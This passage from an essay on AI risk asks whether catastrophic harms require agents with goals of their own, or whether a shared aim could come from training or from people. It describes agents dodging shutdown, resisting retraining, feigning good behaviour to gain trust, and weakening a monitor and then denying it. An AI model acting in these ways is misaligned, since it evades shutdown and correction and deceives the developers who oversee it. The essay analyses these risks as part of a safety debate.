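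Some of the harms people fear most are hard to explain by the goals an agent is assigned. An agent might dodge a shutdown to finish a task, but that reason disappears when the task ends. A system that kept undermining, across unrelated tasks, its developers' efforts to retrain it would need an aim that outlasted each one. So would a system that behaved well for months to earn trust and then used its access for something nobody had asked for.

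Mistakes made in pursuit of assigned goals also tend to have unrelated effects. A thousand agents searching for different things, such as a figure on skin medicines or crime statistics, could cause a thousand separate breaches without getting any closer to control of a country. Their actions add up only if something directs them toward the same end. That could be a goal they acquired in training, since copies of a model share whatever it learned. It could also be a person who assigns them all the same harmful goal, or a company that gives its agents an aim as broad as increasing profits and leaves them to pursue it for years. So their actions can add up even if the agents have no goal of their own, but then somebody has to supply a broad aim and keep them working on it.

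The two monitoring cases may matter more than the Medicare breach, although they did less visible damage, because developers can correct only what they notice. An agent that weakens its monitor and then denies it makes the next problem harder to notice. If the cause is over-persistence, better training might fix it. But if agents turned out to disable monitors that weren't in their way, LeCun and Pinker's case would be much weaker.
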